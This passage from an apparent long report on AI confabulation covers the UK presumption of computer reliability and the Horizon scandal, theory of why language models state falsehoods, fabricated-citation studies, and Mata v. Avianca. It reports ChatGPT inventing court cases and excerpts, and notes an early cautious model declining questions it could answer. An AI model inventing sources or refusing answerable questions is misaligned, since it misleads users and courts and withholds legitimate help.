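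The criminal rule saves time, because prosecutors don't have to call an expert to vouch for every till and spreadsheet. Thimbleby, in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, suggests that the rule also seems intuitive, because people assume that machines that do such impressive things must be reliable. But Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, writes that computer scientists don't accept a presumption that all software is reliable.

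The Post Office supported the 1999 change, according to Computer Weekly. That year it began to introduce Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Faults in Horizon made it look as if money was missing. Self-employed subpostmasters ran many of the branches and were liable for shortfalls, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of them. The Law Gazette reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon.

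To rebut the presumption, a subpostmaster had to find signs of a fault in the other side's system. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that these defendants were not IT experts and lacked the accounting skills to find one. The maxim "garbage in, garbage out" didn't help them either, because if the machine was sound and the figures were wrong, suspicion fell on the person at the till.

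Horizon was a faulty record-keeping system, not a program that filled gaps with plausible text, so its false shortfalls were not confabulations. But like an invented citation, each one was specific and properly formatted, and nothing on the screen marked it as wrong.

The convictions had other causes besides the presumption. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty, often to a lesser charge in the hope of avoiding prison, so no trial tested the figures. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's problems properly or disclose them to the defence.

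An older program, Capture, is another reason for doubt. Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that some branches used it between 1992 and 2000, and that the consultancy Kroll found in 2024 that it was probably faulty too. Section 69 was in force for nearly all of that time. If the convictions based on Capture turn out to be wrong, the stricter rule will have failed to prevent them. The first of these cases was on its way to the Court of Appeal in March 2026, and in October the government announced an independent investigation into the software that came before Horizon.

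In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption. In her foreword, the minister Sarah Sackman summed up the rule as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show it is not. The Law Gazette illustrated its report on the announcement with HAL's claim that no computer of its series had ever made a mistake. The Ministry wanted any reform to cover only evidence that software generates, including AI output, and not evidence such as text messages, breathalyser readings and data extracted from phones. Mason points out that phone extraction reports also depend on the accuracy of software.

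Early in 2026, members of the House of Lords tried to abolish the presumption through the Victims and Courts Bill. Baroness Chakrabarti's amendment, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Ministers of both main parties had resisted such a change. In a speech published on Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron quotes them saying, in nearly identical terms, that almost every case involves computer evidence and that a new rule would slow prosecutions. Lord Arbuthnot replied that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and that their criminal courts have not ground to a halt.

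According to Parallel Parliament, Kidron also objected that it makes little sense to presume computers reliable when AI hallucinations are common. She asked how lawyers would learn to deal with information that "seems plausible but is false". Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March, after talks with the minister gave Arbuthnot the impression that she would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. The bill became law that spring.

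The presumption still applied in late 2026. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made by the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee in June, changed many rules, mostly from 5 October, but not the parts on expert and hearsay evidence. In September, seventeen months after the call for evidence closed, the Ministry was still promising on its web page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

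The Home Office is paying for a trial of AI tools that summarise digital material for police investigators, and plans to introduce them nationwide by 2027. In Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process*, the criminal lawyer Rebecca Smart warns that without clear accountability, people may treat flawed output from these tools as neutral and impossible to challenge.

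## 2018 to 2022: why a model trained to predict text states falsehoods

When OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, the criminal courts of England and Wales had presumed for eighteen years that computers work correctly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's size as 117 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of GPT-3, released two years later. Horizon's false shortfalls came from faults in its software, but a language model can print a false statement while running exactly as its developers designed it to.

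At first, people tended to blame the training text. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that tempt people to repeat popular misconceptions. The best model they tried was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for people, and the largest models generally did worst. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) credits Lin and her colleagues with the name "imitative falsehoods" for such errors. This is "garbage in, garbage out" again, though a bigger model may reproduce the errors more faithfully. But while popular misconceptions appear many times in the training text, an invented court case may not appear there at all, so to explain it we have to look at what pretraining rewards.

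### How a model learns to write a citation

During pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters to reduce a number called the cross-entropy loss. If p is the distribution of real text and q(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x, the loss is

L(q) = E_{x∼p}[−log q(x)]

In words, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a text drawn at random from the real distribution. The negative logarithm is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the model has a low loss when it gives high probabilities to texts that people wrote. Since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and the loss can be computed one token at a time.

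The formula for the loss has no term for truth. Predicting a true sentence that nobody wrote does not lower the loss, and a false sentence counts as much as a true one if people wrote both equally often.

Here is a legal citation made up as an example: *Dunmore v. Halvorsen Freight, Inc.*, 412 F.3d 1187 (11th Cir. 2005). It gives, in order, the two parties, the volume, the reporter, the first page, the court and the year. A reporter is a series of books of court decisions. "F.3d" is the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, which covers the federal appeals courts, and "11th Cir." is the appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia.

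Pretraining data contains a great many citations, all in this form, with "v." after the first party and the reporter after the volume. Some of the content is also predictable. Freight companies' names often end in "Inc.", the Eleventh Circuit's decisions appear in the *Federal Reporter* and not in a state's own series, and volume 412 goes with the year 2005. A model can learn all this from other cases. But no pattern connects Dunmore and Halvorsen with page 1187. A decision's starting page depends on the length of the decisions printed before it, so a model can reliably get the page right only if it has learned that particular citation.

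Suppose a model has learned the form of a legal citation but not the page on which a particular case begins, and 1,000 pages are equally plausible. If it gives each page a probability of 1/1,000, its loss on the page number is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9. If it instead puts 90 percent on one page and spreads the rest over the others, its loss averages about 9.2, because the page it favors is nearly always wrong. Moving half its probability to "I don't know" would also raise the loss, to about 7.6, because in real legal writing a page number almost always follows "F.3d". Pretraining therefore pushes the model toward spreading its probability evenly over the plausible pages.

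The even spread is the best available prediction, and it correctly reflects how little the model has learned about the page. But the program has to pick one page to generate a citation. It picks 1187, and the reader doesn't see the other 999 pages that were equally likely. If the program picks the names and the volume in the same way, every token is a reasonable continuation of the ones before it, but the citation refers to no real case. The *Varghese* opinion that lawyers filed in a New York court in 2023 had a citation of this form.

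Kalai and Vempala make the same point with an example about lunch. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well, but a program that uses equally good predictions to write whole sentences about what a named person ate, where, when and why will write mostly false ones.

Even an abbreviation has a form that a model can learn, since the words it stands for usually start with its letters. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", which both match the letters but are wrong. Claude named an investment fund whose initials don't match.

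### Calibration

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the predicted events happen. A weather forecaster, the usual example, is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days when she gives a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for her other forecasts. Calibrated forecasts aren't necessarily very useful, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated too.

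For models that write text, Kalai and Vempala apply calibration to pieces of information instead of tokens. They point out that trigram models, an old type that predicts each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated word by word but produce mostly gibberish, like Swift's engine. So they group all the statements that the model generates with the same probability. The model is calibrated if each group's share of the model's output matches its share of real text.

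A calibrated model can be wrong most of the time on a group of statements that it generates with equal probability. Suppose it generates each of 1,000 statements about lunches with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so together they make up 10 percent of its output. In real text, 50 of these statements are true and make up 10 percent of what people write, and the other 950 are false and never appear. The shares match, so the model is calibrated on this group, but 95 percent of the statements it generates from the group are false.

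Calibration tends to follow from the training objective. Say the model gives a total probability of 60 percent to a group of texts that make up 70 percent of real writing. Raising all the probabilities in the group by the same factor, and scaling down the rest to fit, would lower the loss. Training is a search for such changes, so it should find this one if the model is flexible enough to make it. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 before post-training fit this expectation, at least on multiple-choice questions.

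### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala first circulated their result in November 2023. To make the mathematics manageable, they assume that the world never changes and that the training text contains no errors. Each document states at most one fact, and the facts are arbitrary, meaning that no rule lets anyone work out one from the others. What Alexa Wilkins had for lunch is arbitrary in this sense, unlike the fact that 572 is less than 120,523, which follows from a rule. They also assume that there are far more plausible falsehoods than facts, and that statements missing from the training text are all equally likely to be true.

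The model will then do badly on facts missing from its training data, so we need to estimate how common those facts are. Alan Turing devised a method for this kind of estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only specimens of their species. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet caught is 20 in 100. Many single specimens suggest that the naturalist has seen only some of the species present.

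The singleton rate does the same for facts. It is the share of training examples that state a fact appearing only once in the training data (Kalai and Vempala call such facts "monofacts"). If it is 20 percent, about 20 percent of the facts in fresh text will be new. A calibrated model has to leave roughly that much probability for statements it has not seen. It has no means of telling the true ones from the false, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

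confabulation rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and the training set is large. If half of all posts about lunches state something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should be wrong in about half of the lunches it describes.

The number of singletons matters because it indicates how many other facts are missing from the training text. The singletons themselves are in the text, and a model may well memorise them, so the result does not imply that models get them wrong.

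### Is this output valid?

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues reached a more general result that also covers questions and the reply "I don't know". They compared writing an output with the easier task of judging whether a finished one is valid. A model that can write without errors can in principle also judge validity, because writing involves rejecting invalid candidates. So a model should make errors when it writes the types of output that are hard to judge.

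Let V be the set of valid outputs and E the set of plausible outputs that contain an error, with |V| and |E| as the number of outputs in each. Someone then makes up a test in which half the items come from real text, which by assumption is all valid, and half are errors picked at random from E. The language model serves as the judge. If it gives an output a probability above 1/|E|, the output passes as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. The result is

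err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model produces an error, and err_iiv is the share of test items that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). δ is a simple measure of miscalibration, the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the cut-off of 1/|E| and the share of real text that does.

The factor of 2 arises because the test is half real text and half errors, which halves the probability of each item. If the judge accepts an error as valid, the model gives that error a probability of more than 1/|E|. The same error appears in the test with a probability of only half of 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

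The judge can also reject valid text. Some real text then lies below the cut-off, and a calibrated model puts about the same share of its own output there. But each valid output below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. The rest of the output below the cut-off must be errors.

A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about half a percent. If the judge is wrong on 10 percent of the test items and δ is zero, the model will write errors at least 19.5 percent of the time. Spelling is much easier to judge because words recur often and follow patterns, so a chatbot that invents a birthday will still spell the month correctly.

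### A worked example with birthdays

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the same paper turns this into a theorem about the singleton rate, written sr. Imagine ten training examples that state birthdays. Einstein's appears five times, Marie Curie's three times, and two come from obituaries that nobody repeated. Two of the ten are singletons, so the rate is 20 percent. With N training examples and a probability of at least 99 percent,

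err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a single question, 364 for a birthday. Ten examples are far too few for the theorem to guarantee anything. With a singleton rate of 20 percent, perfect calibration and a million examples, the guaranteed error is

0.20 − 0.005 − 0.118 − 0 ≈ 0.077

or about 8 percent. With 100 million examples the third term shrinks to 0.015, and the guaranteed error rises to 18 percent. More data does not make the model worse here, because the singleton rate stays the same in both cases. It only makes the estimate of the missing facts more reliable.

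The theorem also has an upper limit. Some calibrated method exists whose error is, with the same probability, at most sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N. For a singleton rate of 20 percent, the two limits are:

| Training examples | Guaranteed minimum error | Maximum error of the best method |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

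Kalai and colleagues summarize the theorem as saying that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, base models should get at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. That is a fair approximation for very large training sets, but the exact guarantee is always slightly lower. The error rate weights each birthday by how often people ask about it, and the theorem assumes that they ask about the same people the training text mentions. If users ask about more obscure people, the rate will probably be higher.

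Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text lowers the singleton rate, because they count toward N. But the model learns to abstain about as often as the writers did, rather than whenever it lacks a fact. The 2026 version of the paper, in *Nature*, rejects the idea that removing errors from the training text and adding abstentions would prevent most confabulations.

### Testing the theory

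The miscalibration in these formulas is hard to measure in a real chatbot, partly because people can word a fact in many ways. For *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns therefore built small models and controlled how often each fact appeared in the training data.

Their simplest models were bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film database entries, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and then had it generate 10,000 new ones. Such a model may join individually correct pairs into a false entry, much like the citation to *Dunmore*. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false entries rose from about 0 to about 50 percent, in a nearly straight line.

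They also trained four larger models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on made-up biographies with details such as a birth date, a college and an employer. Training sets with fewer singletons again led to fewer false statements.

The theory also predicts that making a model worse at predicting text can reduce its false statements. To test this, Miao and Kearns repeated a small part of the training data, which made the models overconfident about the repeated facts. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by roughly 40 percent, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. But in the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition reduced them by only 8 to 10 percent. They also warn that a model may start bringing up the repeated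 facts where they don't belong.

These experiments support the direction of the theory more than its exact figures. Miao and Kearns found that the precise relationship varied a lot between models, so they did not try to check the inequality. The facts were artificial, and the models were tiny by current standards. Kalai and Vempala are also the two reviewers named on the published paper, which makes the review less independent than usual but doesn't invalidate the results.

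A model that gives some probability to statements it has never seen may produce a few that turn out to be true. Kalai and Vempala's assumptions practically rule this out, because they make every unseen statement equally likely to be true and almost all of them false. In science, however, some unseen statements are much better guesses than others. For *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with certain properties and changes to DNA with certain effects. They counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched a result published after the models' training data ended. Training sets with more singletons consistently led to more discoveries.

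They did not measure how many false proposals came with the true ones, but they derived that if every promising guess has a 50 percent chance of being true, the model should produce one falsehood for each discovery. Multivac, which offered no guesses in ten trillion years, would have produced neither the falsehoods nor the discoveries.

*Innovation* (2026) extends the mathematics and derives further lower limits on the confabulation rate. Neither Miao and Kearns nor Uzunoglu and colleagues tested how well the theory describes a full-size commercial model.

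### Is next-token prediction to blame?

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues rejected the explanation that language models, unlike fiction's infallible computers, state falsehoods because they predict one token at a time. A program that has already written "Adam Kalai was born on" does need a date next, whether or not it has learned the right one. But they observed that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and nobody takes that as the reason for their mistakes.

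They argue mathematically that any set of probabilities for whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for each next token, and vice versa, so minimising the loss token by token is the same task as minimising it for whole documents. A machine that produced a complete page in one step would therefore make the same errors if it were fitted equally well to the same text. On this view, the errors come from imitating the distribution of text. An obituary writer usually has the person's date of birth at hand. A model that imitates obituaries learns to state dates as writers do, but it doesn't have their notes.

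This argument covers the probabilities, but not how a program picks tokens or how well a real model can compute. In the birthday example at the start of this report, a program that always chose the most likely token produced a date, but one that compared whole answers would have chosen "I don't know". Kalai and Vempala also allow that a real model may start a sentence it cannot finish truthfully, because it has limited computation for each token. So writing token by token can add errors, even though it isn't the basic cause.

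The theorem in the *Nature* version is the same as in 2025, although the summary appears to attribute hallucination to next-word prediction again, stating that "next-word pretraining creates statistical pressure towards hallucination". Kalai and colleagues use "next-word prediction" there only to mean writing the probability of a text as a product. The wording accurately describes practice, since developers do fit their models to text by next-token prediction, but it doesn't mean that dividing up the text differently would help.

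### The puzzle of invented references

Kalai and Vempala's theorem doesn't explain why models invent references, the kind of error that made confabulation notorious. They observe that references to books and articles usually appear more than once. Even a paper that nobody cites will probably be on its author's CV, on a university web page and in several indexes. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low. Invented references don't contradict the theorem, which only sets a minimum, but something else must explain them.

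Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store every fact. Even if it has far more parameters than there are articles in the world, those parameters also have to encode grammar, arithmetic, several languages and everything else in the training text. Mohsin and colleagues similarly argue that a model of limited size has to compress what it learns, so it cannot store an unlimited number of facts exactly. The facts it loses are likely to be those that follow no pattern, such as dates and numbers. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store references, and that a database filled from the same training text would be more reliable.

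Other errors can occur because a model is poorly suited to its task. Consider the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". A trigram model chooses between "her" and "his" using only the previous two words, "out of", so it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. Modern models have had a similar problem with letters. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few tokens, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1.

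Some requests also have no true answer of the kind the user wants. Kalai and Vempala's example is a prompt that asks for the names of the "15 Elves of San Salami", who don't exist. Similarly, a lawyer may ask for a decision supporting an unusual argument when no court has ever decided that way. Any case the model names in support will then be invented or misdescribed, and the only right reply would be that no such decision exists or that the model doesn't know of one.

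Court decisions may also fit the singleton theorem better than journal articles do. Leading cases appear in thousands of later judgments and briefs, but a routine trial court ruling may never be cited. If many such rulings appear only once in the training text, many others are probably missing from it. None of these studies counted such rulings, so this is a guess.

Finally, a model may have learned the facts and still answer wrongly. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a physicist who did not formulate special relativity could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. A model may pick Einstein anyway, because special relativity and Einstein appear together so often in the training text. Without web search, eight setups of GPT, Gemini,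 Claude and DeepSeek models got between 2.5 and 37 percent of 2,925 questions wrong. In many cases, the same model had answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact on its own.

Hu and colleagues also tested everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Walking is the usual advice for such a short distance, but it leaves the car at home. On 500 such questions, the Gemini model made 18 mistakes and the DeepSeek model made 182. Choosing wrongly between two given options is not the same sort of confabulation as inventing a case, but these mistakes show that missing facts cannot account for all false output. The same tendency to follow familiar associations might also lead a model to cite a well-known case that doesn't support its argument.

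### Is confabulation inevitable?

In 2024 Ziwei Xu and colleagues published *Hallucination is Inevitable*, which bases its argument on the theory of computation. They number all possible language models and all possible questions. They then define the true answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question, no matter how large it is or how its developers trained it. Mohsin and colleagues present a proof of the same type.

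Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model must fail on infinitely many questions. The formula in their proof matches each model with only one question, though listing every model infinitely many times would fix this. They also argue for infinitely many failures from the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever finish running. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can answer this correctly for every program, so a model that always replies yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

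The proofs are about being right on every question, which is a much stricter requirement than never inventing anything. In the argument with the two lists, "I don't know" counts as a failure because it doesn't match the answer defined as true. In the halting problem, the model may only answer yes or no. Mohsin and colleagues consider refusal, but object that it "reveals incompleteness". A machine can be incomplete without inventing anything, though, as Multivac is for most of *The Last Question*, where it never states a falsehood. The list argument also defines the true answers so that they contradict the models, whereas a real fact, such as a person's birthday, doesn't depend on what a model answers.

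In their reply to such claims, Kalai and colleagues describe a machine that would never confabulate. It looks up answers such as the chemical symbol for gold in a database, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This is the lookup machine with arithmetic added, and anyone could build it today. They conclude that confabulation is inevitable only for calibrated base models, since under their inequality a model can make no errors if δ is large enough.

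Their machine settles the logical question, but its range is as narrow as the lookup machine's. Other theorists, whose work Kalai and colleagues cite, have shown that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce some valid output. Yet the computer on the *Enterprise* has almost unlimited range and makes nothing up.

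A useful assistant can do much better than a base model because it doesn't have to imitate its training text. Suppose post-training taught a model to reply "I don't know" about every birthday it hadn't learned, and to answer correctly about the rest. Its output would no longer resemble text by people who mostly knew the dates they wrote down, so δ would be large and the theorem would no longer imply any errors. The model would be badly calibrated in this technical sense, but its users would find it more trustworthy. Whether developers train models this way depends partly on how they grade them, since many common tests give more credit for a lucky guess than for "I don't know".

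## November 2022 to June 2023: the first users and Mata v. Avianca

### Galactica

Two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Meta put a language model called Galactica online for the public to try. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues predicted in *Galactica* (2022) that such models would be "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge".

The researchers wanted to help scientists cope with the volume of new papers. In May 2022, scientists posted an average of 516 papers a day on one preprint server. Search engines could find papers, but people still had to read them. The paper traces this division of labour to J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 described computers that would store and retrieve information while people had the insights. Taylor and colleagues thought that a model that predicts text could replace storage and retrieval. It would absorb the literature into its parameters,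 connect findings from different papers, and write reviews and encyclopedia articles itself.

Galactica's citations were predictions too. Taylor and colleagues put a marker before and after each reference in the training text, and the model learned to predict the text between the markers. A scientist could then write a sentence and have the model supply a reference for it. They report that this worked better than search tools they had tuned for the same task, and that the distribution of predicted citations came closer to the real one as the models grew. But a model can match a distribution and still produce references that don't exist, as Kalai and Vempala's later work on calibration implies.

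The training text was unusually clean, with 106 billion tokens drawn mostly from 48 million scientific papers. The researchers chose it carefully instead of copying large parts of the web, and they compared this approach with expert systems, older programs whose builders set standards for what went in. Anyone who believes in "garbage in, garbage out" would expect this to help. But the researchers acknowledged that a model may "blend information together", and that retrieval would probably still be needed for details such as a particular protein's sequence.

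The demo lasted three days. Training on clean text had not stopped the model from producing what Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, called "alarmingly plausible nonsense". Silicon Republic reported that testers considered the output pseudo-science. On 17 November the researchers announced that they had paused the demo, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022).

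### The warning in ChatGPT's launch post

OpenAI made more modest claims for ChatGPT. The first limitation it listed in the post introducing the program was that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" (OpenAI, 2022).

The company also explained why it couldn't easily fix this. Late in training, people ranked several replies to the same message by quality, and the developers trained the model to write replies like those ranked highly. This stage had "no source of truth", so a convincing falsehood could presumably rank well. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

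The example answers that people wrote for the model could also teach it the wrong behavior, because the best answer depends on what the model has learned, not on what the writer knows. If a trainer writes out a birthday that the model hasn't learned, the example teaches it to make up dates. Writing "I don't know" for a birthday it has learned teaches it to withhold facts.

In one of the sample conversations in the post, a user pastes in faulty code and ChatGPT replies with something close to "insufficient data", saying that it is difficult to tell what is wrong without more context. In another, a user asks about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT, a sibling model, writes that Columbus was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT points out that he died in 1506. But OpenAI warned that ChatGPT might claim not to know an answer and then answer correctly when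 the question was slightly reworded.

The warnings soon reached the press. The Decoder's *OpenAI founder warns against ChatGPT use for important things* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder, had advised against relying on ChatGPT for anything important. In January 2023, Axios wrote in *What ChatGPT can't do* that ChatGPT has "no yardstick for assessing accuracy".

### Counting invented references

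People asked ChatGPT for references anyway. In early 2023, librarians reported that people were requesting nonexistent articles whose titles had come from the chatbot. Newspapers had the same problem. In April, Chris Moran, an editor at the *Guardian*, described how a researcher had asked one of its journalists about an article missing from the paper's website, wondering whether the *Guardian* had changed the headline or taken the article down. The journalist couldn't remember writing it, but thought it sounded plausible. ChatGPT had made it up. These stories don't show how common the problem was, but researchers soon began to measure it.

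In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) found six earlier studies with 732 references in total, of which 51 percent were fabricated. The rates in individual studies ranged from 17 to 94 percent, though the highest came from a study of only 18 geography references.

In the first week of April 2023, Walters and Wilder had two versions of ChatGPT, the free GPT-3.5 and the subscriber-only GPT-4, write short papers on the same 42 topics. The topics suited first-year college students and included the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. Each prompt asked for at least five scholarly sources. Walters and Wilder then searched for all 636 references in library catalogues, search engines and publishers' websites. They counted a work as real if its title and authors roughly matched, even when other details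 were wrong. If a work seemed not to exist, they also looked through the relevant issue of the journal.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| References | 222 | 414 |
| Fabricated, all types | 55% | 18% |
| Fabricated, journal articles | 73% | 18% |
| Fabricated, books | 23% | 8% |
| Fabricated, book chapters | 70% | 70% |
| Real, but with a substantive error | 43% of real works | 24% of real works |

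The figures for book chapters rest on only 33 references, but the drop in the overall rate is large. The number of references per paper also nearly doubled, from 5.3 with GPT-3.5 to 9.9 with GPT-4. A GPT-4 paper therefore still contained almost two fabricated references on average, compared with about three in a GPT-3.5 paper.

The fabricated references were difficult to spot. Of the invented articles, 98 percent had the name of a real journal. All the references followed American Psychological Association style, and the real and invented ones had the same kinds of small formatting mistakes. With GPT-3.5, 18 percent of the invented references included a web link, compared with 5 percent of the real ones. Only one of the 84 papers contained a warning that its references were samples and "not meant to represent actual sources".

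A model that only predicts text can produce a correct reference if it has seen that reference often enough to memorise it. This would fit the lower rate for books, if books on such general topics appear in more reading lists than single articles do, and it would fit the errors in the real references, which were mostly in years, volumes and page numbers. Walters and Wilder suggest instead that ChatGPT may try to recognise references and copy them exactly, because a program that only predicted text might be expected to get all of them wrong.

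They also have a sensible explanation for why scholars don't check. Researchers routinely rely on statistics programs without recalculating the output by hand. That trust is justified, but people may extend it to a chatbot simply because it is software too.

Fabricated references have since become less common, but they still appear. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 195 of 2,736 references on orthopaedic surgery, or about 7 percent, were fabricated. Fewer than half of the 2,736 were correct in every detail. The studies used different topics and prompts, so their rates are only roughly comparable.

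### A brief for Roberto Mata

The first widely known case of a lawyer filing such references was *Mata v. Avianca*. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) sets out the events. Roberto Mata sued the airline in February 2022, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit and injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. Avianca moved the case to the federal court in Manhattan. In January 2023 it asked Castel to dismiss the suit because the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers only two years to sue.

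To excuse the delay, Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit for suing. Avianca had filed for bankruptcy in May 2020, as the programmer Simon Willison (2023) notes in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, and American bankruptcy law automatically suspends lawsuits against a bankrupt company.

Steven Schwartz did the research. He had practised law in state courts for about 30 years but was not admitted to this federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers. Their firm's legal database, Fastcase, gave them only limited access to federal cases, and Schwartz found nothing there. He then tried ChatGPT, which he knew about from his college-aged children and from articles on the benefits of AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* reprints most of his declaration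 to the court, in which he wrote that he had taken ChatGPT for "a highly sophisticated search engine".

Schwartz's first prompt asked ChatGPT to "argue" that the defendant's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing under the convention. ChatGPT gave the one-sided argument he had asked for but named no cases. He then told it to "provide case law in support", to "show me specific holdings" and to "show me more cases". ChatGPT "complied by making them up", Castel wrote. A database that held no such cases would have returned nothing, and Schwartz might have dropped the argument.

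LoDuca filed the brief on 1 March 2023 and declared under penalty of perjury that it was true. He had checked its flow and grammar but had not read any of the cases it cited. On 15 March Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find most of the cases, listed seven by name, and said the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, but neither of them withdrew the brief.

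Castel searched for the cases too and could not find several of them. On 11 and 12 April he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. LoDuca asked for an extension, saying he was on vacation, but it was Schwartz who was away.

Schwartz found two of the nine decisions on Fastcase. He asked ChatGPT for copies of another six, and it produced what looked like excerpts. He could not find the ninth, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*. LoDuca filed the eight documents on 25 April with a sworn statement that six of them might include "only what is made available by online database". He did not name the database, but Willison noticed that the first five attachments showed a down arrow from ChatGPT's web page, so they were evidently scans of screenshots.

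The next day, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they had looked up the docket numbers, which a court assigns to its cases, and found different cases under them. On 4 May Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions. Schwartz admitted on 25 May that the cited cases had come from ChatGPT.

### The case that Schwartz couldn't find

Castel questioned both lawyers on 8 June, with close to 70 people in the courtroom. *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself* (Weiser and Schweber, 2023) describes gasps and giggles from spectators during Schwartz's answers. He testified that he had assumed ChatGPT was "like a super search engine" and that he had been "operating under the false perception that this website could not possibly be fabricating cases".

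The lead case in the brief was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Schwartz testified that he had looked for the full decision and could not find it, but cited it anyway. Castel notes that Schwartz may have searched before the March brief or only before the April filing. Schwartz told the court that his reaction to Avianca's reply was that "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere." He thought the decision might be unpublished or difficult to access. Neumeister (2023), in *Lawyers tell angry New York judge that A.I. tricked them*, quotes him as saying he had believed the cases came from "some source I did not have access to".

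This would have been reasonable if ChatGPT had been a search engine. When one database has a record that another lacks, the first is probably larger. But a failed search means something different if the source can invent cases. Suppose that one in every hundred of a source's citations is an invention, and that a good search misses 2 percent of real cases. Of 10,000 citations, 100 are inventions, and the search finds none of them. It also misses 198 of the 9,900 real cases. The chance that a missing case is an invention is therefore

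100 ÷ (100 + 198) ≈ 34%

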